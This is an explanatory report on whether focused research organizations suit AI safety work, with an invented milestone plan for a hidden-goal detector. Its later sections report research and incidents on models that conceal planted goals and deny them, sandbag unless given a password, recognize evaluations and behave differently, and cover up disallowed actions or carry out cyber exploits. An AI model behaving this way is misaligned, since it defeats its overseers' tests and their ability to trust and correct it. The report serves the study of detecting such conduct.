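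Araki started Artemis in 2024 as a $35 million FRO to develop better laboratory animals than mice for medical research. Mice do not menstruate or age as people do, and Araki argued that relying on them holds back the search for drugs. Artemis had advisers, a small team, an exit plan and measures of progress. Araki had spent hundreds of hours interviewing scientists about what they needed, and left a job to work on the project. Artemis was to launch without Convergent in less than a year, but it never got the money, and Araki closed it in December 2025.

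In *What I did wrong with Artemis*, Araki partly blames the way FROs raise money. Founders often have to promise a set of milestones in return for a large commitment, which makes it hard to change the details of a plan while looking for donors. A start-up, by contrast, can change direction several times in its early years without surprising its investors. Marblestone and Gamick have since moved away from rigid milestones for the FROs they support, so they seem to accept at least some of this criticism. Araki also admits being unwilling to compromise on the details and waiting for a donor who agreed with all of them.

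Artemis had very few potential donors. Araki estimates that fewer than ten people in the world have more than a billion dollars available, are giving it away now and want to understand a particular branch of science. Artemis was also unfashionable, because donors were excited about AI and increasingly sceptical of animal research. Araki had opened pitches with technical details and now thinks the vision should have come first. But a better pitch might not have been enough. In late summer 2025, mentors who had worked at ARPA-style agencies suggested that Araki had chosen the wrong problem or the wrong solution.

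Being the only founder made all this harder, and so did the long wait. An FRO needs a team committed enough to impress donors before there is any money for salaries. Araki suspects that many FROs fall apart at this stage, before any philanthropist has looked at them.

Artemis failed to raise money, so its case is no evidence of how well FROs do research, but it does illustrate a tension in the model. FROs are supposed to build useful things that are too dull to attract other funding, yet their founders have to win over a handful of very rich people. Araki advises the next founder to fit the project to the current mood, if only as a "wrapper". AI safety projects may find fundraising easier, because donors want to hear about AI. Convergent's list of funders already includes the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the last two are established supporters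 of AI safety work.

### The record so far

According to FAS's *Emerging Technology*, an early gift of $50 million paid for two new FROs and doubled Convergent's portfolio. By December 2025 Convergent had launched ten FROs, or twelve counting the two British ones. It says it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders since 2021. That would average about $33 million for each of the twelve, though some of the money presumably went on Convergent's own staff and studies. The ten American FROs listed in Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organizations* work mainly on biology and the brain, with one each in climate, astrophysics and mathematics. Convergent lists two of them under artificial intelligence, but both study the mind or brain, and neither is presented as a safety project.

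The 27-fold gain in protein analysis presumably came from the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, the FRO in that field. Marblestone and Gamick credit it with a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples that researchers can analyse in parallel. If the two figures refer to the same advance, an ordinary laboratory's costs may fall less than 27-fold, because running more samples at once does not cut every cost in proportion. Other FROs have released what Marblestone calls the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets, and a global atlas of where adding alkaline material to the ocean would remove carbon most efficiently.

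Several of these products arrived within about four years of Convergent's founding, but Marblestone and Gamick define true success as a "scaled revolution" across a whole field, comparable to what cheap DNA sequencing did for biology. Apart from Lean, which mathematicians and AI developers have adopted widely, it is too early to say that any FRO has come close.

The first transitions are also recent. In December 2025 Marblestone told FAS that a small number of FROs had become new non-profits and that the first major commercial spin-outs would follow soon. News of Merge Labs, a brain-interface company co-founded by Forest's chief executive, Sumner Norman, came the next month. According to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, the company raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI. That is several times the budget of a typical FRO. Investors evidently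 value the people and ideas around Forest, but their interest is weak evidence that Forest has given researchers a tool they can freely use.

Nearly all of this information comes from people with a stake in the model. Marblestone and Rodriques developed the idea as fellows of FAS, which published their interview. ARIA is paying for two of the FROs it describes. The Tony Blair Institute published its report on FROs jointly with Convergent, according to Convergent Research's *In the News*. Araki has less reason to exaggerate the model's merits but still believes in it, and thanks Marblestone for his help.

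Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of FROs as a group. Twelve organizations in very different fields are too few for a statistical study like Goldstein and Kearney's of ARPA-E, and most have not finished their work. An outside researcher could still learn something now from the proposals that Convergent and ARIA turned down. The case for FROs depends on the claim that universities and companies would not otherwise build the tools that FROs build. That claim will look much weaker if many of the rejected British projects exist in some other form in a few years.

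## Which AI safety problems suit a focused research organization?

Convergent's advice to would-be founders can serve as a test for AI safety projects, although Convergent wrote it for science in general. Marblestone told FAS that founders should say exactly what they will build, and that a plan to investigate a question or work on a general area is too vague. Convergent Research adds that anyone who can do a project in a university laboratory or a start-up should do it there, because an FRO takes so much work to set up. With one addition for AI, the advice comes down to six questions:

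- What will the team build?
- Who will use it, and for what?
- Does it need many specialists, especially engineers, working together on one system?
- Could an existing organization do it with more money?
- When will the team have finished?
- Will the product still be useful after several new generations of AI models?

The added question, about new models, matters because FROs are slow to start. At the pace of Convergent's UK competition, an FRO proposed in December 2026 would open in early 2028 and, if it ran for five years, close in 2033.

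The Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, does well on all six questions. It began in July 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use and able to handle much larger proofs, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*. Mathematicians were already using the language, but universities give little credit for maintaining it. Better AI models make Lean more useful because the proofs they write need checking too. The team's plans still change often, and in September 2026 it switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps because its field was moving too quickly to plan a year ahead.

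Few safety projects fit so well. A well-defined tool with eager users is also an attractive business, so a company may build it without a focused research organization.

### Six candidates

The table rates six kinds of safety project using the questions. "No other home" means no existing organization could do the job simply by getting more money. The ratings are judgements, and someone with a particular design in mind could reasonably change several of them.

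| Candidate | Clear product | Known user | Needs one team | No other home | Finite end | Outlasts new models | Fit, and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted verification tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Good for tools that help people write and check specifications. Companies already work on automatic proof. |
| Hardware that can prove how chips are used | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Good as engineering, but chipmakers or governments would have to adopt it. |
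| Shared interpretability infrastructure | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fair for a common research platform. Particular methods go out of date. |
| Evaluation suites | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Poor, because tests need constant renewal and standing institutes already write them. |
| Datasets of models with planted flaws | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Fair, but an ordinary grant may be enough. |
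| Theory of how to align systems smarter than people | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Poor, because nobody can yet say what to build. |

### Verification tools and Atlas Computing

AI models can now write many of the proofs that formal verification needs, but people still have to decide what they want from the software and check that the specification captures it.

Atlas Computing, a US non-profit, has been working towards better tools for this since October 2023. It started with two staff and nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs. It originally aimed to build prototypes and a community around the ideas behind Safeguarded AI.

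Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* proposes four tools. One would turn plain-language descriptions into specifications, and another would help people compare specifications and spot missed cases. The other two would write programs from specifications and prove that the programs meet them. The intended users include operators of power plants and other critical infrastructure. Atlas cites an estimate from one project that verified code cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code, and argues that AI could remove much of the extra cost.

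Atlas also worked on a roadmap with the Topos Institute. Lin (2024), in *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, presented it as a way to shift the advantage in cybersecurity to defenders. Lin preferred methods that construct a program to be correct from the start over having a language model write it one fragment at a time.

Convergent Research came to a similar list independently or, perhaps more likely, with some help from Atlas, which was contributing to its roadmap in 2025. Its *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, a public catalogue of missing scientific tools, has an entry on provably secure software. The entry covers tools for specifications and for generating code and proofs, and ways to fit verification into engineers' existing work. Convergent thinks earlier programmes neglected important approaches because they assumed AI had nearly stopped improving.

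Companies have since taken up much of this work. Miyazono (2025) reported in the March *Atlas Computing updates* that Atlas had hired Jason Gross for a ten-month grant. By April, according to Miyazono's next update (2025), Atlas had spun him out to pursue more ambitious work on turning informal statements into formal ones. Gross later started a company, Theorem Labs.

Galois, one of the companies that worked on HACMS, has joined Math, Inc. in a project to verify critical infrastructure with AI. RAND, a US research institute, conceived and funded the project. Galois' *High Voltage* says AI could cut verification from person-years to person-days, and that the partners still have to show it works at scale. *How to solve secure program synthesis* argues that none of the companies in this area has yet solved the whole problem, but an FRO that set out to automate proofs would compete with all of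 them and with the leading AI developers.

Specification tools look like a better choice for an FRO. As better models make proofs easier to produce, people will want specifications for far more software. There is also a case for a neutral supplier, because a company that both writes a specification and sells the proof has a reason to choose properties that are easy to prove. Customers and regulators would benefit from open tools for checking what a specification leaves out.

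Atlas Computing is developing an AI tool to generate, review and validate specifications, and it began with cryptography. The project is funded by Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* award. In a collaboration with the Beneficial AI Foundation, Atlas would check that a specification is right, and the foundation would check that the code meets it. According to Atlas's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, Miyazono, Atlas's chief executive, is designing an FRO for such tools with Convergent. Atlas gives no budget or launch date for the FRO.

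Funding so far is far below FRO scale. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*, a page of public accounts, lists a total of $2.07 million raised, about a tenth of the budget of a small FRO. The total includes $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences and $75,000 from Amazon. Around March 2026, Atlas had $167,000 and an estimated annual budget of $423,000, so its balance would have covered less than five months.

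Its plans had also broadened by then. Miyazono (2026), in *Atlas Computing updates*, described a new strategy of finding neglected problems and building organizations to solve them, and listed about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone. Atlas was still recruiting and raising money for this. Choosing the problem before the organization is sensible, but a specification FRO would now have to compete with many other ideas for the attention of a very small staff.

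### Hardware that can prove how chips are used

Someone who visits a data centre cannot see what its chips are computing, so a developer or a country could agree to a rule about training or running powerful AI models and then break it in secret. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be confident that no credible attempt to evade them would succeed. It proposes hardware that guarantees compliance. For example, a device attached to a chip might prove that a company had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power without revealing its model or data.

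An FRO could do this well. Chip designers, cryptographers and specialists in tamper-proof packaging would have to work together on one device, because a weakness in any part could let an attacker in. A red team could test the result, much as hackers tested the HACMS quadcopter. The device would still be needed if AI models came to work differently, although it might have to be redesigned for new chips.

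Several people have tried to start such projects. Atlas turned its work on the subject into a company, Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Earendil was to produce technical designs and manufacturing recipes for the security layers. In April 2025 Miyazono saw interest among funders in large, coordinated efforts on both hardware governance and AI-assisted verification. That August, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Dalrymple, 2025) proposed privacy-preserving hardware checks to build trust and limit misuse. Dalrymple wrote it in a personal capacity while directing a programme at ARIA.

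The hardware team in the UK residency came closest to an FRO, although ARIA did not fund it. It pitched its plan under the heading "Hardware for trustworthy AI", according to Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*.

The main difficulty is finding someone to use the device. An AI developer gains little from a device that restricts it, and a chipmaker has little reason to add one unless customers or governments insist. Governments may not insist until they have seen a working device. An FRO could give them one by building and testing an open design before any agreement exists, and rival countries might trust a design they can inspect more than one company's secret product. But even if the FRO finishes on time, nobody may be willing to install the device.

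A political objection is that hardware for enforcing safety rules might also let a government enforce other rules, including ones its citizens would hate. Convergent's review of possible harms to society would have to address this, and a good design would need to limit who can change the rules and how.

### Tools for looking inside and testing models

Interpretability researchers often need to run a large model, record its internal activity and alter parts of it to see what changes. A platform that let any university do this could suit an FRO, because it needs a lot of engineering and computing but would produce few papers. Its users would be easy to find. The platform could fall out of use if researchers abandoned the technique it was built for, so a service that gives access to a model's internals without assuming a particular technique would probably last longer.

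*AI Could Go Rogue*, the main safety page of Convergent Research's Gap Map, lists a more ambitious project, AI tools that automatically explain and verify the behaviour of other AI systems. These tools would be very useful, but it is hard to tell when a team would have finished, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, and there is no agreed way to check.

The page lists eight missing capabilities, some much readier for engineering than others. A team could build tamper-proof hardware, and perhaps also defences against training data poisoned to make a model misbehave later. The page also lists studying the neural basis of human social instincts to learn how AI systems might safely interpret and imitate human behaviour. This is a research question, and by Marblestone's own advice it would be a poor basis for an FRO.

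Some of the entries have little support. Convergent Research's *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Local AI Enclaves* describes "digital fortresses" for processing sensitive data and supports the idea with a single essay. Convergent calls the first version of the map far from comprehensive and invites criticism. The safety entries are best read as suggestions for further study, since Convergent has not reviewed them nearly as thoroughly as it reviews a full FRO proposal.

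Evaluation suites, which are sets of tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, are a clear product with obvious users. But the tests become less useful over time, because new models may get nearly everything right, questions end up in training data, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. A suite that an FRO finished in 2030 could be useless by 2031. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute already write and run tests, and a permanent organization with a steady budget can keep replacing old tests. An FRO might do better to build software for creating and running tests, since this changes more slowly than the tests do.

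Researchers deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal, or to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, and then give it to others who try to find the flaw. Because the makers know what the flaw is, they can tell whether a detection method works. A large, well-documented collection of models with planted flaws would be a useful public good, like shared datasets in other sciences.

Building a dataset of models with planted flaws may not require an FRO. A university group with a grant of £1 million could train many small flawed models, and a company could do the same with larger ones. An FRO would make more sense if the dataset had to cover hundreds of flaws across many kinds of model and keep adding new models as they appeared. Even then, methods that find planted flaws might miss those that arise naturally in training, so enlarging the dataset would not necessarily make it more useful.

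### The FROs that exist

Lean is the closest to AI safety of Convergent's twelve FROs, though its main users are mathematicians. Convergent's list doesn't include every FRO, since other people can start them independently, but it shows that the model's leading promoter has not yet found an AI safety project, a team and a donor that fit together.

ARIA meanwhile tried to create a new safety organization with a budget similar to a small FRO's. In June 2025, ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025) invited applications for £18 million to fund a single founding team, which would run all the research in the next phase of Safeguarded AI's machine-learning area. The organization would have been broader than an ordinary FRO, because it was to take on a whole research agenda as well as build something. ARIA cancelled the plan that November.

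### When nobody knows what to build

Much of alignment research is still exploratory. Researchers disagree about what it would mean for a system smarter than its makers to be safe, and about which methods might work on one. If funders demand a fixed product at this stage, they may get a well-made tool based on the wrong idea. The team would also have an incentive to keep building the tool after learning that the idea was wrong, because a focused research organization exists to deliver its product.

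By contrast, Resolution, the non-profit that launched as Sequent in June 2026, has no announced end date or fixed deliverable. Its founders hope to find principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations people cannot easily control. Their possible research areas range from game theory to how neural networks learn, and the final list will depend on which research directors they hire.

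The founders think these areas need one another. In a method called debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge in the hope that the honest side will win. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy, but this would be useless if practical training never led the systems to adopt it. Learning theory could help to determine whether training would do so. A five-year FRO assigned to build a debate system might have finished most of the engineering before anyone noticed such a problem.

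Their other reasons for a large organization are more practical. Developers may refuse to share their newest models with a group that cannot keep them secure, and one security system can protect many research projects. The founders also expect AI systems to do much of the research, which will take a lot of computing, and they believe one large organization can raise money for this more easily than many small ones. If the early work goes well, they want to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million. That would be at least $1 billion, about what Rodriques and Marblestone once proposed to spend on 16 FROs.

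Big institutes can become slow and uniform, so Resolution plans to give each research director much freedom over hiring and research direction. The directors will all report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. This structure might preserve some advantages of small teams, though it is too early to know.

The weakness of Resolution's approach is that it has no product or end date, so donors will find it hard to tell slow progress from none. The founders are also not confident that AI will automate enough of the work in time. AI systems make mistakes, which are especially hard to catch in research that depends on judgement about which questions matter. An FRO's planned closure would at least force a decision about whether to continue. But a deadline doesn't help researchers work out what to build, so on balance Resolution's founders seem right not to have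 chosen an FRO.

The inventors of FROs would probably agree. Rodriques told FAS that an organization's form must follow from its mission, and that some independent laboratories should be open-ended. He co-founded one, FutureHouse, which he does not regard as a typical FRO. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also chosen a broader mission for his new non-profit, LawZero. Bengio says in *Introducing LawZero* that it will research ways to reduce dangers including misuse and loss of human control.

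Exploratory work may still produce projects for FROs later. If theorists found a training method that gave good reasons for confidence, someone would have to turn it into reliable software that every developer could use. Resolution already hopes to give similar organizations access to the tools it builds for automating research, although sharing them may conflict with the security developers demand.

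Both kinds of organization need experienced leaders, who are scarce. Resolution's founders say a shortage of researchers who could join founding teams is holding back the funding of alignment work, and admit that their own hiring may make the shortage worse. Miyazono reports that many grantmakers complain that too few organizations have the right skills and contacts. Artemis, by contrast, had a founder but no donor. Several donors are already looking for AI safety projects, so a good founder may be harder to find in this field than the first $20 million.

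## Can alignment research be held to measurable milestones?

Exploratory alignment research has no finished product to inspect, so funders need another way to tell slow progress from none. DARPA makes researchers name their tests before the work starts. Its *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote for judging proposals. DARPA still uses them for every programme it considers. ARPA-H, the US health agency built on the same model, has added its own questions, including one about cost and access, as the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024) shows.

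Most of the eight questions in DARPA's Heilmeier Catechism are no harder to answer for alignment than for other fields. The last, which asks for mid-term and final "exams", is harder.

### An invented proposal

Suppose a programme manager wants to spend £15 million over three years on detecting hidden goals (aims that a language model pursues but denies having). The budget and targets in this example are invented, but the account of existing methods is accurate.

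| Heilmeier question | Answer for the invented project |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Build a tool that examines a language model and reports whether it has a hidden goal, and what the goal is. |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They question the model, read its written reasoning, or use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Good probes can often tell whether a denial is false, but an auditor has to suspect a particular goal first. |
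| What is new, and why should it work? | The tool would combine probes with AI agents that search for goals nobody has named. The bet is that false denials look different inside a model, whatever the goal and however the model acquired it. |
| Who cares? | Developers and government testers who must decide whether a model is safe to release. |
| What are the risks? | The tool may work only on goals that researchers planted. A developer might also train models against it until it stops working. |
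| How much will it cost? | £15m: £7m for three detector teams, £3m for making test models, £2m for an independent testing team and £3m for computing. |
| How long will it take? | Three years. The manager releases £4m at the start, £5m after month 12 and £6m after month 24. |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | The four tests in the next table. |

The exams use models with planted goals, and the testing team keeps the models sealed until each exam.

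| Month | Exam | Target | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The testing team checks whether 40 planted goals affect the models' work on tasks that were not in their training. | 30 of the 40 goals do | Under 20: pause the detector work |
| 12 | Models deny having a named goal, which some of them really have. | Catch 90% of false denials, with false alarms on 1% of true ones | Under 60%: drop the detector |
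| 24 | The same exam, with goals planted by a method the detector teams have never seen. | No more than 15 percentage points below month 12 | More than 40 points below: end the project |
| 36 | The tool examines 100 models with hidden goals and 300 without. Nobody names a goal. | The right goal within three guesses for 60 of the 100, and at most 8 false alarms among the 300 | None, because the money has run out |

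The target for month 12 is close to the best published result. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. They then compared a model that truthfully denied having a goal with one that falsely gave the same denial, so nobody could have told the denials apart by reading them. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

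An auditor who does not know what to look for might have to ask about 100 possible goals. At a false-alarm rate of 3% per question, a model with no hidden goal would then set off about three false alarms. The final exam therefore counts false alarms per model, not per question.

Searches without a named goal have been much less successful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these scores include no penalty for false alarms.

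A milestone for a detector has to specify the false-alarm rate, because a detector can have a high AUROC, the usual summary score, and still miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random case of the behaviour it looks for above a random case without it. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

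The number of test models matters too. If a detector raises no false alarms on 60 clean models, the testing team can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 5%. To show a rate below 1%, the detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 300. The invented exam allows eight false alarms in 300, which is just enough to show a rate below 5%. Even that rate would cause trouble in practice. If 20 of every 1,000 models had hidden goals, a tool that met the final target would find about 12 of them and might raise up to 49 false alarms.

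### Planted goals may be too easy to find

All four exams rely on a planted goal being a fair substitute for one that a model picks up by accident in training, and there is a good deal of evidence against this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 planted models with their versions from before the extra training. The extra training had left such strong marks that an AI agent could identify the training's purpose from the models' internal activity on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and would probably leave much fainter marks. An auditor of a commercial model may also have no earlier version to compare it with.

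The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, but detection rates still varied widely. Quirks were often hardest to find when planted by the method closest to a developer's real training. They were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model with the quirk. Using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, an AI investigator identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these imitators, against 41.1% on models trained directly.

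Deception is harder to detect when a model has not been told to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on deceptive answers from two models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when researchers had told a model to deceive, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when they had not.

Some planted models may not be lying. A model trained to call the sky green might believe that it is green, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then built 13 models whose beliefs they could check. One of these, trained to believe that its user was female, chose feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but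 denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The invented month-6 exam is a check of this kind.

On the 13 verified models, detectors that read internal activity or answer probabilities had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so a coin toss scores 0.50. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were prompted to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues got their much better results in the same setting four months later, so the earlier failure did not show a permanent limit on probes.

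The best remedy is to vary the test models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, and one whole method of planting is held back for the month-24 exam. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that makers should also check that their models still chat normally and remember ordinary facts, because a damaged model is a poor stand-in for one that people use.

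A detector that passed would not depend on one method of planting goals, but goals that arise naturally could still differ from any that researchers know how to plant. The month-6 check also biases the later exams by excluding the best-hidden goals, because the testing team can confirm a hidden goal only if it shows up somewhere. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the same circularity in their models.

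### A good score on the wrong thing

Detector teams will work to raise a published score if their funding depends on it. *AuditBench* shows how working towards a score can mislead people even when nobody is trying to cheat. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing tools and judged each version of a tool by whether its output contained useful clues, because full investigations were too expensive to run every time. Some tools that produced good clues gave the investigating agent little help. The agent used the tools too rarely, could not separate the clues from noise, or drew no conclusion from them. One tool, meant to push a model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

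Ordinary mistakes can also inflate a score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold; the corrected figure was 73.2%. A manager who read only the original team's progress reports would probably have missed the discrepancy.

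Sealed test models and outside testers help with both problems. An opponent who wants the detector to fail tests it harder, as the HACMS hackers did with the quadcopter. Alignment researchers call this kind of contest an auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one on sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people made five models. Two performed worse than they could unless a prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

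A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, and then 80 more with training allowed. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each honest model was. It also had to submit evidence that a referee could follow. After the first phase, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. After the second, it had classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

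A funder could use such a game as a milestone, and a defeat like this one would be very informative. But the game is too small to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. It also takes too much labour to scale up easily. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, and at that pace the 400 models in the invented final exam would take about 19,200 hours, or some 12 years of one person's work. The manager would have to run the large exam with AI agents and reserve human opponents for a handful of models.

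This combination still has gaps. The flaws the red team plants might be harder to find than natural ones, or just different from them. The sealed models also become less secret with use, since the detector teams learn something about them from every result. The testing team would need new models for each exam, and perhaps new ways of planting flaws, which is why £3 million of the hypothetical budget is for making models.

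### Models that recognize the exam

A model with a dangerous hidden goal would have good reason to behave well whenever it detected a test, and many models can detect tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 test records and 333 records of real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than its predecessors.

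Models' ability to recognise tests has already weakened real safety evaluations. In January 2026, Apollo Research, a safety lab, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model's output described the situation as a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's own alignment assessment. For a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness that did not always appear in words, so reading the model's reasoning would not reveal all of it.

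The invented project is somewhat less exposed than tests of behaviour to models recognizing that they are being tested, because a probe needs the model only to deny its goal, not to act on it. Still, a model's internal activity may differ between a test and ordinary use, so the project could check whether models can recognize the exam before trusting the result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. An extra month-24 milestone might require that the models score no higher than 0.60 at recognizing the exam, with a failure counting against the exam rather than the detector.

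That measurement is difficult as well. Li and colleagues found that the source of the "real" conversations affected the scores, because conversations written by Claude models looked more real to every judge. The best wording of the question also varied from model to model. Their method measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and it relies on an honest answer. It cannot show whether the model would notice the test unprompted or change its behaviour. Models in 2029 may also recognize tests that models in 2027 did not.

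### The case nobody has confirmed

HACMS could hire hackers to attack a real quadcopter, but a hidden-goals project has no equivalent test, because nobody can supply a confirmed example of a highly capable model strategically concealing a long-term goal of its own. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of examples is the main bottleneck in deception research. They compare some deceptive behaviour in models to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without thinking about what its owner believes. A detector that catches this kind of learned reflex might still miss deliberate strategic deception.

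Smith and colleagues considered five ways round the problem and found all of them useful but insufficient. One is to count a case as deception only when the deception is explicit in the model's written reasoning. This gives clear labels, but a detector trained and tested on them might detect only deception that models write down. Another is to study misbehaviour in real use, where it can be hard to establish why a model acted as it did.

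Real misbehaviour has become easier to find since they wrote. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. A project could mix records of such incidents with similar but harmless cases and see which ones its detector flagged. This is probably the best available check on whether success with planted goals carries over to real cases. It would require the developers' cooperation, since a probe needs access to the model's internal activity. The incidents are also evidence only of bad actions, which do not necessarily come from a lasting hidden goal.

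The invented project's value would depend on how people used its lie detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a strong hope, that they will justify claims such as "this model does not have that goal" with 95% confidence. They judged the strong hope well out of reach. The later success of Hollinsworth and colleagues makes the weak hope more plausible, but it came from planted goals, so natural examples are still lacking. Passing all of the project's milestones could support the weak hope, but would not justify releasing a model on the basis of the detector alone.

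### Fixed aims and movable goals

Convergent Research learned from its own FROs that numerical milestones can also fail simply because the right goals are hard to predict years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick report that many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing specific, quantitative goals into contracts, but the teams learned most from hands-on failures that no plan had foreseen. Start-up metrics did not solve the problem, because growth in revenue or users is a poor measure of whether a team is building a fundamental research tool.

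Convergent now advises FROs to fix an overall aim, which it calls a North Star, and to treat most other goals as provisional. Teams set specific intermediate goals that build confidence or prompt a change of approach, and revise their near-term plans several times a year. Quarterly objectives can be as modest as rerunning one set of samples. These goals and plans are separate from the go/no-go points that test a project's premise.

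Recent work on lie detection supports this flexibility. A contract signed in June 2026 might have required a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the models of Cooney and colleagues by 2029. That target would have looked ambitious, since most detectors scored 0.65 or less at the time. But others had reached it by October 2026, so the team could have spent three years working towards an outdated target.

The company interpretability teams have also moved towards nearer-term goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nearer-term goals make progress easier to see, but a funder who required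 them of every project would have little to offer theorists like those at Resolution. Those theorists could still agree to test a premise, for example by naming a prediction about small models that would count against their theory if it failed.

If its goals can move, a team can describe any failure as a lesson and carry on. People are slow to stop even when they have little money at stake. Araki became convinced in October 2025 that Artemis would not work, but took another month or two to accept it. An FRO with 20 employees and several years of funding has far more reason to delay, and Marblestone and Gamick report no case of a go/no-go point ending an FRO.

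Publishing changes to milestones would make excuses easier to spot. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original text and target dates of past safety goals, and records when and why they left the company's current list. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of matching the participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It said it was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027 and explained how it would judge the result. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties. Anthropic judged the result itself, however, which makes the claim of success less reliable.

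The invented project could combine this openness with an outside examiner. Detector teams could rewrite their quarterly plans and propose new targets, and the testing team could raise a target when a better public detector appeared. Only the testing team could change a stop rule, and it would have to publish its reasons before seeing the results. A detector that caught 55% of false denials at month 12 would lose its funding, even if its makers had learned a lot from building it.

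## How was the UK's Safeguarded AI programme designed?

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to replace testing with proof where an AI failure would be very damaging, because a model can pass every test researchers give it and still fail in a situation nobody thought to try. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, proposed in the February 2024 programme thesis that an AI system running something like a power grid should come with a proven upper limit on the probability that it causes harm.

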